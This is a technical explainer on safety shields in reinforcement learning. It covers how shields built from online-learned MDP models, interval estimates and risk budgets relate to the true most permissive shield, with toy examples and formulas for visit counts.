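# When a safety shield learned online converges to the most permissive shield of the true environment

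## What is a shield, and how is one built from a model still being learned?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The errors it makes while learning can also do real damage, as when a delivery drone hits a building. A shield is a rule, meant to prevent such errors, that determines which actions the agent may take at each point. Engineers can compute a good shield if they know how the environment responds to every action. Often they don't, so they have to build the shield from a model that is learned gradually from the agent's own experience. The question is whether a shield built this way eventually allows everything that a shield computed with full knowledge would allow.

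### States, actions and a small example

The standard mathematical model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. A state-action pair, or pair for short, is a state together with an action available in it. The support of a pair is the set of next states it can lead to with positive probability.

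A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An episode is one run of the agent from the starting state. It ends after a fixed number of steps, or sooner if the agent reaches a goal or a bad state. A reset then returns the agent to the start. Bad states are those the designer forbids, such as a collision.

A toy environment with four states (Home, Corridor, Room and Bad) can show most of what can go right or wrong. Every episode starts at Home, and reaching Bad ends it.

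| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Home | wait | Home |
| Home | east | Corridor |
| Home | north | Room |
| Corridor | west | Home |
| Corridor | jump | Home with probability 0.9, Bad with probability 0.1 |
| Room | wait | Room |

Jump is the only action that has a random outcome and the only one that can reach Bad. Room is safe, but an agent that enters it stays there until the reset.

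### What a shield allows

The simplest shields assign each state a set of allowed actions. Some shields also use the history of the episode. For example, the shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) tracks how much more risk the agent may take. A shield can give the agent the list of allowed actions before the agent chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards.

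What counts as safe depends on how much risk the designer accepts. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute from probabilistic guarantees. Under an absolute guarantee, the shield allows an action only if the agent can avoid bad states forever afterwards, whatever the environment does. Under a probabilistic guarantee, it allows an action if the chance of reaching a bad state stays below some limit. This chance is usually calculated over a fixed number of steps, assuming the agent acts as safely as it can afterwards. In the example, the shield blocks jump if the limit is zero and allows it if the limit is 20 percent.

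Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield of the common probabilistic kind evaluates each decision separately, without counting the risks the agent has already taken. Under the looser limit, the agent may therefore jump, land at Home, walk back to Corridor and jump again. An agent that sets out to jump seven times has a 52 percent chance of ending up in Bad, even though each jump is within the limit.

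The true shield is computed from the environment's real transition probabilities by reasoning backwards from the bad states. Any other shield is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. If that model omits a dangerous transition, the shield will allow actions that can cause it.

Shields for reinforcement learning were first built from a model supplied in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computed the shield before learning began, from a safety specification and a coarse description of the environment. It proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, in the sense that for every action the shield blocks, there is some environment fitting the description in which that action could end in a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced probabilistic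 limits. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) re-estimated transition probabilities while a traffic-light controller was running and recomputed the shield at regular intervals, but still took the structure of the environment as given. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) and *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) inferred the structure itself from recorded runs.

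### The online loop

The procedures differ in detail but share a skeleton, which Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out as a single algorithm:

1. **Act.** In state s the agent takes an action a that the current shield allows, and the environment moves to a next state s′.
2. **Count.** The learner adds one to its tally for the triple (s, a, s′). Summing over next states gives the number of visits to the pair (s, a).
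3. **Estimate.** From the tallies the learner works out a model of the transition probabilities.
4. **Recompute.** It derives a new shield from that model, as if the model were the environment.
5. **Act again**, under the new shield, with all the old tallies kept.

The first two steps happen at every move. Estimating and recomputing take far more computation, so Brorholt and colleagues do them once every 1,000 episodes by default, and Tappler and colleagues used the same interval. Meanwhile, the agent keeps learning about rewards as usual. Each new shield changes the actions available to the agent, which for the agent amounts to a change of environment. The usual result that reinforcement learning still converges behind a shield assumes a fixed shield.

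In step 4, the model may at first be so vague that no action in a state passes the test. Brorholt and colleagues then allow the actions whose estimated safety is within a small margin of the best available, so that the agent always has an action to take.

Suppose the shield in the first episode of the toy example allows wait and east at Home, and west at Corridor. The agent waits, goes east, comes back west, and the episode ends. Three state-action pairs now have one visit each. North, jump and waiting in Room have none, but step 3 must still produce an output for them.

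### Point estimates and interval models

The simplest model is a point estimate, a single number for each transition. The obvious choice is the observed frequency, so if 10 of 100 jumps ended in Bad, the estimate is 0.10. This estimate is unreliable after only a few visits. Five jumps all land at Home with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, and the learner then gives the only dangerous transition in the environment an estimate of exactly zero.

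A common repair is to start from imaginary earlier visits to every possible next state. Brorholt and colleagues use a formula with a prior weight w for each of the k possible next states:

estimate = (w + visits to s′ − 1) / (k·w + visits to the pair − k)

With w = 1, the estimate is the plain frequency. After five safe jumps, the estimated risk of Bad is 14 percent with w = 2 and 39 percent with w = 10. If the limit is 20 percent, the shield therefore allows jump with w = 2 and blocks it with w = 10, based on the same five observations. The estimate is a single number and doesn't show how much data it is based on.

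An interval model keeps that information. For each transition it holds a lower and an upper bound, and the gap between them shrinks as visits accumulate. One standard construction puts a margin on either side of the point estimate, using a general bound on sampling error known as Hoeffding's inequality. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the margin as

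η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

where N is the number of visits to the pair and δ is the chance, accepted in advance, that the true probability lies outside the interval. To cover the whole model at once, the learner divides one overall error chance among the uncertain transitions. In the example only the two outcomes of jump are uncertain if the designer already knows which transitions exist, so an overall error chance of 10 percent leaves δ = 0.05 for each. Because N sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times the visits.

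Other interval constructions narrow faster but give up the finite-sample guarantee of containing the true value. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) starts with a wide prior interval, weights it as if it came from a handful of earlier visits, and updates both ends as data come in. With a prior weighted as 5 to 10 visits, 10 falls in 100 jumps give an interval of roughly 9 to 18 percent for the risk of jumping, while Hoeffding's margin gives one from near zero to 24 percent. These intervals can also widen again when new data contradict them.

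Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields built from plain frequencies with shields built from intervals in three simulated environments, each in two variants. At small and moderate sample sizes, the shields built from frequencies earned good rewards but often missed the required safety level. The shields built from intervals met it, but earned less reward when data were scarce. In one variant of the game Pacman, the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

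### Two readings of one interval

A shield has to answer yes or no for each action, and an interval leaves room for both answers. Brorholt and colleagues give the case of an action whose risk of reaching an unsafe state lies somewhere between 10 and 30 percent, where the application tolerates 20. A pessimistic shield, which much of the literature calls robust, assumes the worst model consistent with the data. It reads the risk as 30 percent and blocks the action. An optimistic shield assumes the best consistent model, reads 10 percent, and allows it. (With δ = 0.05, that is the interval the learner would hold after 185 visits with 37 bad outcomes.)

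The real risk of jump is 10 percent. If exactly one jump in ten ends in Bad and the limit is 20 percent, the two readings for jump change as follows.

| Jumps so far | Interval for the risk | Pessimistic shield | Optimistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | near 0 to 40% | blocks | allows |
| 100 | near 0 to 24% | blocks | allows |
| 400 | 3.2 to 16.8% | allows | allows |

The pessimistic shield starts out too strict and loosens, while the optimistic one starts out too lenient and tightens where an action's true risk exceeds the limit. With a limit of 3 percent, the optimistic shield would allow jump after 100 tries and block it after 400. A learner can also use both approaches, as Suilen and colleagues do when they explore under optimistic assumptions and compute the final policy under pessimistic ones.

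*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses "optimistic" and "pessimistic" differently. There, the words describe what a shield assumes about the agent's behaviour on paths the current run did not take. The distinction is unrelated to missing data, because the model is fully known.

### Does the loop end at the true shield?

If the agent keeps trying every state-action pair, the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities and the intervals shrink toward them. The pessimistic and optimistic readings of the intervals then come to agree on which actions to allow, except for actions whose true risk is exactly at the limit. For those actions, the upper end of the interval stays above the limit however long the agent learns, so a pessimistic shield never allows them.

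That exception matters when the limit is zero, because the risk of every perfectly safe action then equals the limit exactly. No number of harmless visits brings an upper bound down to zero. Likewise, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that intervals alone cannot prove that a transition is absent. The usual solution is to assume a known minimum transition probability, so that enough visits without a bad outcome rule that outcome out. With a limit of zero, only the support, meaning which transitions are possible, needs to be learned. Someone who already had the full graph of possible transitions, which Brorholt and colleagues, Galesloot and colleagues and Suilen and colleagues all assume, could therefore compute the absolute shield before the first episode.

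The assumption that the agent keeps trying every pair is the more serious problem. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can ensure that every pair is tried, because they draw between 10 and 20,000 samples for each pair from a simulator before the shield exists. Their shields approach the performance of one with the true model. Galesloot and colleagues use a fixed dataset collected by an earlier policy. It may have large gaps, but the shield did not cause them. When the shield is learned online, it can cause gaps, because the agent gathers data only where the shield lets it go.

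In the toy example with a limit of zero, an unknown graph and a pessimistic shield, every pair might lead to Bad before any data arrive. The designer therefore has to supply a seed, meaning some pairs that the learner may treat as safe from the start. If the seed is waiting at Home, the agent can only wait. The tally for that pair climbs into the thousands, but the tallies for east and north stay at zero and the shield never changes. North is harmless, but the agent never learns this. Resets don't help because they return the agent to Home, where the same actions are blocked. Knowing the graph and accepting a 20 percent risk would free north and east but not jump, because the pessimistic shield needs data from about 185 jumps, with one in ten ending badly, before it will allow the first.

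Brorholt and colleagues, who saw their own loop stall in practice, attribute this to the shield's inability to distinguish actions that are risky according to the data from actions with too little data to judge. A pessimistic shield blocks both. It may be as permissive as its data justify, much as the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues is minimal for the description it starts from, and still be far less permissive than the true shield.

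Researchers who build such loops have mostly responded by allowing some untried actions. During training, Tappler and colleagues treat an action they have never seen as harmless, as if it left the agent where it was. They assume that it leads to a violation only when they build the final shield, because making that assumption during training would prevent exploration. Waga and colleagues also allow unseen actions, having found that early models often misclassify safe actions as unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues keep the pessimistic shield but let the agent's occasional random moves bypass it. All three approaches let the agent go through the door to Room. They also let it make its first jump, since before any visit the learner has no evidence to distinguish jump from north.

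## Which shield could the learner converge to?

A learned shield can converge only if there is a specific shield for it to converge to. If the designer accepts no risk, there is exactly one candidate, and a short algorithm finds it. If some risk is acceptable, the candidate depends on how the risk limit applies, and under the most natural reading of that limit there may be no most permissive shield.

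### Certain safety

The safe region is the largest set of states from which some choice of actions avoids the bad states with certainty. A program can compute it by deletion:

1. Start with all states except the bad ones.
2. Delete every state that has no action whose possible next states all lie in the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.
4. Allow a state-action pair if its state and all its possible next states have survived.

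*Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* (Ehlers and Moldovan, 2012) describes this procedure for a game in which one player tries to stay safe against an opponent. In an MDP, chance replaces the opponent. This makes no difference when safety must be certain, because any run into a bad state that an opponent could cause takes finitely many steps, each with positive probability, and so will sometimes happen by chance.

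In the toy example, Home, Corridor and Room remain after step 1. The agent can stay among them by waiting at Home, going west from Corridor or waiting in Room, so step 2 deletes nothing. The shield allows the five of the six pairs that lead only to these states and blocks Jump because it can lead to Bad.

The repetition matters when the danger lies further ahead. Suppose Corridor had no west action, so that an agent there could only jump. The first pass would delete Corridor, and the shield would then block east at Home, even though east never leads directly to Bad. Alshiekh and colleagues give a more practical example, a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Once opened, its valve must stay open for at least three seconds, during which up to two litres per second can flow in and none may flow out. Opening the valve at 94 litres could therefore fill the tank to 100, so the shield forbids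 opening it above 93.

There is only one largest set, because if an agent can stay forever inside each of two sets of states, it can also stay forever inside their union. No safe policy leaves this largest set, the safe region, because outside it every policy has some chance of reaching a bad state. A shield that blocks exactly the state-action pairs that can leave the region is therefore both safe and maximally permissive, meaning that it blocks no action a safe policy could use. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) states this as a theorem for games and gives a computing time proportional to the number of transitions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes it as a classical result and notes that the shield needs no memory of the episode so far.

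None of the four steps uses a probability, so the shield would be the same if jump led to Bad once in a million tries instead of once in ten. *Average Case Analysis of the Classical Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) makes the same point about the wider class of problems that ask whether some policy meets a goal with probability one. The algorithms for these problems need only the graph of possible transitions. The drawback is that any non-zero probability, however small, can break such a guarantee, as *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) notes.

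This dependence on supports alone makes the learner's task easier. Six pairs give only 64 possible sets of allowed pairs, so a learned shield that converges to the true shield must equal it from some point on. An agent that keeps trying a pair will, with probability one, see all its possible next states after finitely many visits. The learner also needs a minimum transition probability to tell that it has seen them all. It doesn't have to learn every support. For example, a pessimistic shield blocks jump before any data arrive, and so does the true shield, so the two can agree on all six pairs even if the agent has never jumped.

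### With a positive limit, there may be no best shield

Suppose the designer sets a limit above zero on the probability of reaching a bad state at any point in an episode. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, by Heck and colleagues, extends the classical shield's two properties to this setting. A shield is safe if every policy stays within the limit once the shield has corrected it. It is maximally permissive if it never alters a policy that already stays within the limit. The classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero. For every limit strictly between zero and one, the paper proves that there is a five-state environment in which no shield has both.

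In their example, the agent starts with a single available action, which leads to a left or a right room with equal probability. Each room offers a careful action, which leads to safety, and a reckless one, which always leads to Bad. The limit is 50 percent.

| Policy | Chance of reaching Bad | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless on the left, careful on the right | 50% | yes |
| Careful on the left, reckless on the right | 50% | yes |
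| Reckless in both rooms | 100% | no |

Suppose some shield were both safe and maximally permissive. An agent arrives in the left room and chooses the reckless action. Blocking that action would alter the safe policy in the top row, so the shield has to allow it. By the same reasoning, it has to allow the reckless action in the right room. But then an agent can be reckless in both rooms, which always leads to Bad.

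Looking at the history of the episode doesn't help, because an agent in the left room has the same history under the top policy and the bottom one. The policies differ only in what the agent would have done in the room it didn't enter. The limit applies to all branches together, but a shield acts on one branch at a time. A limit of zero avoids this conflict because every branch must then be free of risk, whatever happens on the others.

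The fork also works with other limits. If the limit is 20 percent, the fork could randomly send 20 percent of runs to each room and the rest straight to safety. An agent could again be reckless in one room but not in both.

### Saturated shields

One response is to assume how the agent would have acted in the branches it didn't take. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield by assuming that the agent would have acted as safely as possible, and a pessimistic shield by assuming that it would have acted as dangerously as possible. In the fork, the optimistic shield allows the reckless action in both rooms, and the pessimistic shield allows it in neither. More data about the environment would change neither shield, because the assumptions concern the policy and not the model.

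A better compromise is a saturated shield. It is safe, and it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the fork, one saturated shield allows recklessness only on the left and another only on the right. If agents can randomise, there are infinitely many. For any p between 0 and 1, a shield can allow the reckless action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, for a total risk of

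0.5·p + 0.5·(1 − p) = 0.5

No saturated shield allows everything that another saturated shield allows, so permissiveness gives no reason to prefer one over another. Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has at least one saturated shield, but their general proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no algorithm for finding one.

One procedure approaches a saturated shield from data. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, and the procedure records every choice the agent proposes, including those the shield overrides. After each episode, it goes through the recorded choices one at a time and computes the risk of the worst policy the shield would permit if it also allowed that choice. If the risk stays within the limit, the shield allows the choice from the next episode on.

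Suppose an agent in the fork always tries to take the reckless action. If the first episode takes it to the left room, the procedure adds the reckless action on the left. Adding the one on the right would then raise the worst-case risk to 100 percent, so the procedure permanently rejects it. If the first episode goes right, the opposite happens. Two copies of the same learner in the same environment can therefore end up with different shields because of one chance outcome, and both shields are correct. Heck and colleagues warn that adding choices of little use early can keep out more useful ones later.

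The fork also shows why the procedure waits until an episode ends to update the shield. If it updated during the episode, an agent arriving on the left would immediately be allowed to act recklessly there, because the shield would not yet allow recklessness on the right, and vice versa. Each shield would be safe, but the agent could act recklessly on whichever side it reached.

A shield built online can be much more permissive than the classical shield. In a small grid with a pit, an agent trained only for reward had a 12.5 percent chance of falling in, already below the 20 percent limit. The classical shield allowed 2 percent of the agent's choices, and the shield built online allowed 94 percent. In a drone-delivery task under the same limit, the classical shield allowed 21 percent and the online shield allowed 54 percent. A shield built from recorded runs allowed 66 percent in the drone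 task, or 24 percent if it had to ignore the history of the episode. In most benchmarks, the shields built from recorded runs came close to their highest permissiveness within about 40,000 construction steps.

All of this assumes complete knowledge of the MDP, so the procedure learns only which choices to allow. A learner that must also estimate the transition probabilities would still have many saturated shields to choose from, even if its estimates were perfect.

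Ranking the candidates by a score narrows the choice. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, look for a rule that allows as many actions as possible while every policy that obeys it meets the requirement. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, do this for interval models, maximising the number of allowed pairs under worst-case probabilities. In the fork, though, the left-hand and right-hand rules each allow four of the five pairs, so the designer still needs a way to break the tie before the learner has a single target.

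### A limit at each state

A simpler way to get a single target is to give up the limit on the whole episode and judge each state separately, as the common probabilistic shields do. In the version that Brorholt and colleagues take from Galesloot and colleagues, with a limit θ and a look-ahead of h steps, the shield allows action a in state s if

P(safe for h steps | take a in s, then act as safely as possible) ≥ 1 − θ

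Under the environment's real transition probabilities, this quantity has one value for each pair. So each choice of θ and h defines exactly one true shield, except in states where no action passes the test and the shield falls back on the safest available actions.

When θ is 20 percent, the true shield allows all six pairs, including jump. But ten jumps reach Bad with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. A learner could therefore match this shield perfectly and still not guarantee that the risk per episode stays within 20 percent.

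The same rule can also be too strict. In the fork with a limit of 50 percent, the reckless action fails the test in both rooms, because taking it in either room leads to Bad for certain. The shield therefore blocks two policies that are safe over the whole episode. Judging states separately doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it guarantees neither of the two properties that the theorem shows cannot be combined.

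The shield the learner could converge to also depends on how many steps the shield's look-ahead covers. One of Brorholt and colleagues' test environments offers two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, and the other gives more reward but carries a risk that builds up along the way. The limit on risk was 5 percent. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the trained agent took the higher-reward road, and 40.1 percent of its episodes ended unsafely. With a look-ahead of at least 100 steps, none did. More data would hardly have helped the shields with the shorter look-ahead, because they were already pessimistic about the model, and better estimates tend to make a pessimistic shield more lenient.

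Changing the test that the shield applies at each state changes which shield the learner could converge to. The probabilistic shields that Jansen and colleagues introduced block an action if its risk is more than a set multiple of the safest available action's risk. In the toy example, the safest action has zero risk, and any multiple of zero is zero, so this shield blocks jump whatever the multiple. Heck and colleagues saw the same thing in all their benchmarks, each of which had a policy with no risk.

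### A budget that the agent divides

It is also possible to keep the limit on the whole episode and still have a single target. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach a number to the agent's current state. This violation budget is the largest probability of reaching a bad state that the agent may still run from there. At each step the agent chooses an action and also decides how much budget it will have in each possible next state. If y is the current budget and y(s′) the budget for next state s′, the shield allows the combination when

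Σ P(s′ | s, a) · y(s′) ≤ y

and every y(s′) is at least the lowest risk achievable from s′. For Bad, that lowest risk is 100 percent.

In the toy example with a limit of 20 percent, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2 and keeps it while walking to Corridor. Jumping uses 0.1 of it, which is the 10 percent chance of landing in Bad times the full budget of 1 that Bad requires. The agent can spread the remaining 0.1 over the 90 percent of cases in which it lands at Home, so its budget there is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111.

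| Jump | Budget before | Needed for Bad | Budget after landing at Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20% | 10% | 11.1% |
| 2nd | 11.1% | 10% | 1.2% |
| 3rd | 1.2% | 10% | (blocked) |

Two jumps carry a total risk of 19 percent. After surviving both, the agent can still use the remaining 1.2 percent of its risk budget, because the inequality only has to hold on average over its own random choices. It may jump a third time with a probability of about 12 percent, which brings the total risk to exactly 20 percent.

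In the fork, the agent has to divide its budget before it knows which room it will enter. With a starting budget of 50 percent, the budgets for the two rooms can add up to at most 100 percent. An agent that plans to be reckless in only one room, whichever it is, can put the full 100 percent there and carry out its plan without interference. An agent that wants to be reckless in both rooms would need 200 percent. So this shield keeps every policy within the limit and still allows every safe plan.

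Heck and colleagues proved this impossible for shields whose decisions depend only on the agent's past and the choice it now proposes. The budget shield also uses the agent's advance declaration of how it will divide the risk, which distinguishes the two policies with identical histories. The problem would return if someone placed a finished policy without budgets behind the shield. Someone would then have to divide the budget for that policy, and any fixed division would rule out some safe policies.

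With the real transition probabilities and exact minimum risks, the inequality determines which combinations are allowed for every state and budget, so there is one true budget shield. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall prove that every policy learned behind it is safe and that the best safe policy is available to the agent. The learning problem is larger, though, because the agent has to choose budgets as well as actions. In their experiments, the shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly in two grids where the direct route to the goal ran too close to lava.

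That version needs a known model. The robust shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues published in 2026 uses the same budgets with an interval model and requires the inequality to hold in the worst case. After 400 jumps, with one in ten ending badly, the Hoeffding interval from the earlier example gives an upper bound of 16.8 percent on the risk of jumping. The robust shield then allows one jump, which reduces the budget to 3.8 percent, while the true budget shield allows two. To allow both, the upper bound has to fall below 10.6 percent, which takes about 59,000 jumps at the same confidence level. The state-wise shield needs only about 185 jumps before it allows unlimited jumping, so how much data the learner needs depends heavily on the target shield.

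### Three meanings of convergence

Even with a single target, "the learned shield converges to the true shield" can mean three things.

In the strictest sense of convergence, the learned shield and the true shield allow the same actions in every state. An online learner may have no safe way to achieve this. Suppose a successful jump landed the agent on a ledge instead of at Home, and that the agent could safely wait there. With a limit of zero, the true shield allows waiting on the ledge but blocks jump, the only way to get there. An agent that never takes an unsafe action will never collect data about the ledge, so a pessimistic shield will never allow waiting there.

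Disagreement on states that a safe agent never reaches does it no harm, so it may be enough for the learned and true shields to agree on the states the agent can reach from the start. Alshiekh and colleagues also suggest removing unreachable states from a finished shield to simplify it. For shields that list allowed actions state by state, "reachable" can mean reachable under either the learned shield or the true one. If the two shields allow the same actions at the start, they lead to the same next states. If they also agree on those states, they lead to the same states after that, and so on. Agreement on every state still matters to a designer who may later want to start the agent somewhere else.

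In the weakest sense of convergence, the best reward an agent can earn behind the learned shield approaches the best it can earn behind the true one. This is guaranteed if the two shields agree on reachable states, but it can also happen when they disagree. If Room offers no reward, a shield that blocks north forever doesn't reduce what the agent can earn. If the designer later puts the reward in Room, the same shield prevents the agent from earning it. Convergence in this sense therefore holds only for a particular task.

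Reward is still the more natural measure for the budget shield, because budgets are real numbers and, after any finite amount of data, the learned shield will usually grant slightly smaller budgets than the true one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore state their result in terms of reward. For every safe policy, some policy that obeys the learned shield earns almost as much, and the possible shortfall shrinks as the model improves.

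Reward also determines whether it matters which saturated shield a learner reaches. If acting recklessly earns the same reward in both rooms of the fork, an agent can earn as much under the left-hand shield as under the right-hand one. But if it earns reward only in the right-hand room, a learner whose first episode happened to go left has permanently lost that reward.

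## How many visits make a state-action pair known?

A state-action pair is known once the learner has visited it m times, where m is the count threshold for relying on the pair's estimate. In an environment with 400 pairs, a reasonable m can be 234 or 55,000, depending mostly on whether the shield needs only the support (which next states are possible), as it does with a limit of zero, or the probabilities as well.

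### From optimism to pessimism

The idea comes from research on how an agent should explore. E3, by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, and R-max, by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, made it standard. Both algorithms appeared in journals in 2002, and both count visits and use an estimate only once the count is high enough. Until then, R-max assumes that the pair leads to the highest possible reward, which draws the agent to visit the pair until it is known.

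Interval estimation, which Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman analysed in 2008, replaces the yes-or-no threshold with an interval around each estimate and plans with the most favourable values inside it. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter adapt the method to dangerous environments in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2021). They point out that interval estimation explores only what might lie on the way to the goal, whereas R-max explores everything.

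R-max and similar algorithms treat an unknown pair as highly rewarding, and if they are wrong, they only lose reward. A pessimistic shield instead treats an unknown pair as if it led to Bad. If the visit threshold m is too high, R-max wastes time on useless pairs, while a shield keeps blocking harmless actions. If m is too low, a shield lets the agent take an action that can end in Bad.

A known pair need not be safe. A pair is certified when the current shield allows it because the evidence shows it to be safe. Under a limit of zero, jump can become known without ever being certified. A single fall proves that jump can reach Bad, but jumps without a fall only make it less likely that the learner has overlooked something.

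### Finding every possible next state

Suppose every transition that exists has a probability of at least p_min. If a pair can lead to some state, each visit misses that state with a probability of at most 1 − p_min, and m visits in a row all miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p_min)^m. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, require this to be no larger than an accepted error chance d, which gives

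m ≥ ln(d) / ln(1 − p_min)

The d in this formula is the error chance for a single transition, so the learner has to divide its total error chance among all the transitions it could overlook. With a p_min of 0.05, no state-action pair can have more than 20 next states, because 20 probabilities of 0.05 add up to 1. 400 pairs therefore have at most 8,000 transitions. If the total error chance is 0.05, d is 0.05/8,000, or about six in a million, and m is 234.

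The toy example shows what happens when m is too low. Jump ends in Bad one time in ten, so with m = 20, about 12 percent of learners would see 20 jumps without a fall, record Home as jump's only next state, and allow jump. A learner that keeps counting would correct the mistake, but only after a fall the shield was meant to prevent. Raising m to 44 brings the chance of this mistake below 1 percent.

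Adding pairs costs little. Ten times as many pairs raise the threshold of 234 by only 45, because the number of pairs enters through a logarithm. Lowering p_min costs a lot more:

| p_min | Visits per pair (400 pairs, total error 0.05) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 234 |
| 0.01 | 1,353 |
| 0.001 | about 15,900 |

A designer who sets p_min too high loses the guarantee without any warning in the data, while setting it too low only wastes time. If the designer sets p_min to 0.05 but some transition has a probability of 0.01, then 234 visits miss that transition 9.5 percent of the time.

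Ashok and colleagues consider p_min a light assumption in many applications. In chemical systems, for example, bounds on reaction rates are usually available, and for a simulated system the modelling code often contains the probabilities. The assumption is harder to justify where the dangerous transitions are rare faults. Engineers may know which faults can happen but not how rare the rarest one is, in which case they are better off supplying the graph.

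A learner doesn't need the whole graph if it is given the number of next states for each pair, because it can stop visiting a pair once it has seen that many. Five of the six pairs in the toy example have a single next state, so one visit to each of those five would be enough. Ashok and colleagues ran the same method for half an hour with and without this information. On a model of a wireless network with 2,954 states, the learner given the number of next states determined the probability of reaching a target almost exactly. The learner given only p_min narrowed the probability to an interval 0.87 wide, close to the maximum width of 1.

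### With neither the graph nor p_min

If the learner has neither, no number of clean visits proves that an outcome is impossible. An outcome with a probability of one in ten million has about a 90 percent chance of never appearing in a million visits. A larger m doesn't solve this, because for any m an outcome can be rare enough to be missed.

This matters because even a tiny probability can have a large effect over an unlimited number of steps. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tossing a coin until it comes up heads. The probability that heads eventually appears is 1 if the coin has any chance of heads, and 0 if it has none. Any finite run of tails is compatible with both cases.

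Visits in which an outcome does not occur still put an upper bound on its probability, which can be enough for a shield that tolerates some risk over a fixed number of steps.

### Estimating the probabilities

With a positive limit, the learner has to know each probability to within some margin w. Setting the Hoeffding margin equal to w and solving for the number of visits gives

m = ln(2/d) / (2w²)

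where d is the error chance allowed for one transition. Let the 400 pairs have four next states each, which makes 1,600 transitions, and keep the total error chance at 0.05. Then d is about 0.00003. For a margin of 5 percentage points, m is about 2,200, and for 1 percentage point it is about 55,000. How small w has to be depends on how errors in the model add up over the shield's look-ahead.

Much of this cost comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded quantity and makes no use of the fact that each visit either reaches the state in question or doesn't. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, compared the alternatives for learning an MDP from samples. One they recommend is the Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934. If k of N visits led to the state, the upper end of the interval is the probability at which k or fewer would turn up only δ/2 of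 the time. The lower end is the probability at which k or more would turn up only δ/2 of the time. In formulas,

lower end = B⁻¹(δ/2; k, N − k + 1)

upper end = B⁻¹(1 − δ/2; k + 1, N − k)

where B⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative beta distribution, a standard function in statistical software. The lower end is 0 if k = 0, and the upper end is 1 if k = N. Like Hoeffding's, the interval contains the true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ at any sample size fixed in advance.

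The Clopper-Pearson interval improves on Hoeffding's most when the observed frequency is close to 0 or 1, and a safe action's frequency of disaster is close to 0. After 100 visits without a disaster, with δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the probability of disaster is 13.6 percent under Hoeffding and 3.6 percent under Clopper-Pearson. Increasing the number of such visits to 400 halves Hoeffding's bound and cuts Clopper-Pearson's to about a quarter.

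Meggendorfer and colleagues also use less of the error budget. A pair with one possible next state needs none of it, and a pair with two needs it for only one estimate, because the second probability is 1 minus the first. In the toy example with a limit of 20 percent, the pessimistic shield needs about 185 jumps before it allows the jump action if the budget covers two estimates, and 150 if it covers one. Switching to Clopper-Pearson as well reduces this to 50.

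The intervals also offer another way to establish the support. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add up the lower ends for all the next states seen so far. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, less than p_min of probability is left over, which is too little for another transition. (Meggendorfer and colleagues print the condition as a sum "greater than p_min". This must be a slip, since a single next state would soon satisfy it.)

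For a pair with one next state, the sum rule takes 248 clean visits with the d from the 400-pair example, only slightly more than the count rule's 234. For a pair that splits evenly between two states, it takes more than 8,000, because the lower ends of both intervals must be within about 2.5 percentage points of the true probabilities. A learner that needs only the support can find it in far fewer visits with the count rule. The sum rule makes sense for a learner that is computing the intervals anyway.

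### Three estimators

Suilen et al. and Brorholt et al. tested learners based on three estimators. MAP (maximum a posteriori) is the smoothed point estimate. PAC (probably approximately correct) adds Hoeffding's margin around that estimate. LUI (linearly updating intervals) uses intervals that start wide and can widen again.

The LUI rule for each end of the interval is

new end = (n · old end + k) / (n + N)

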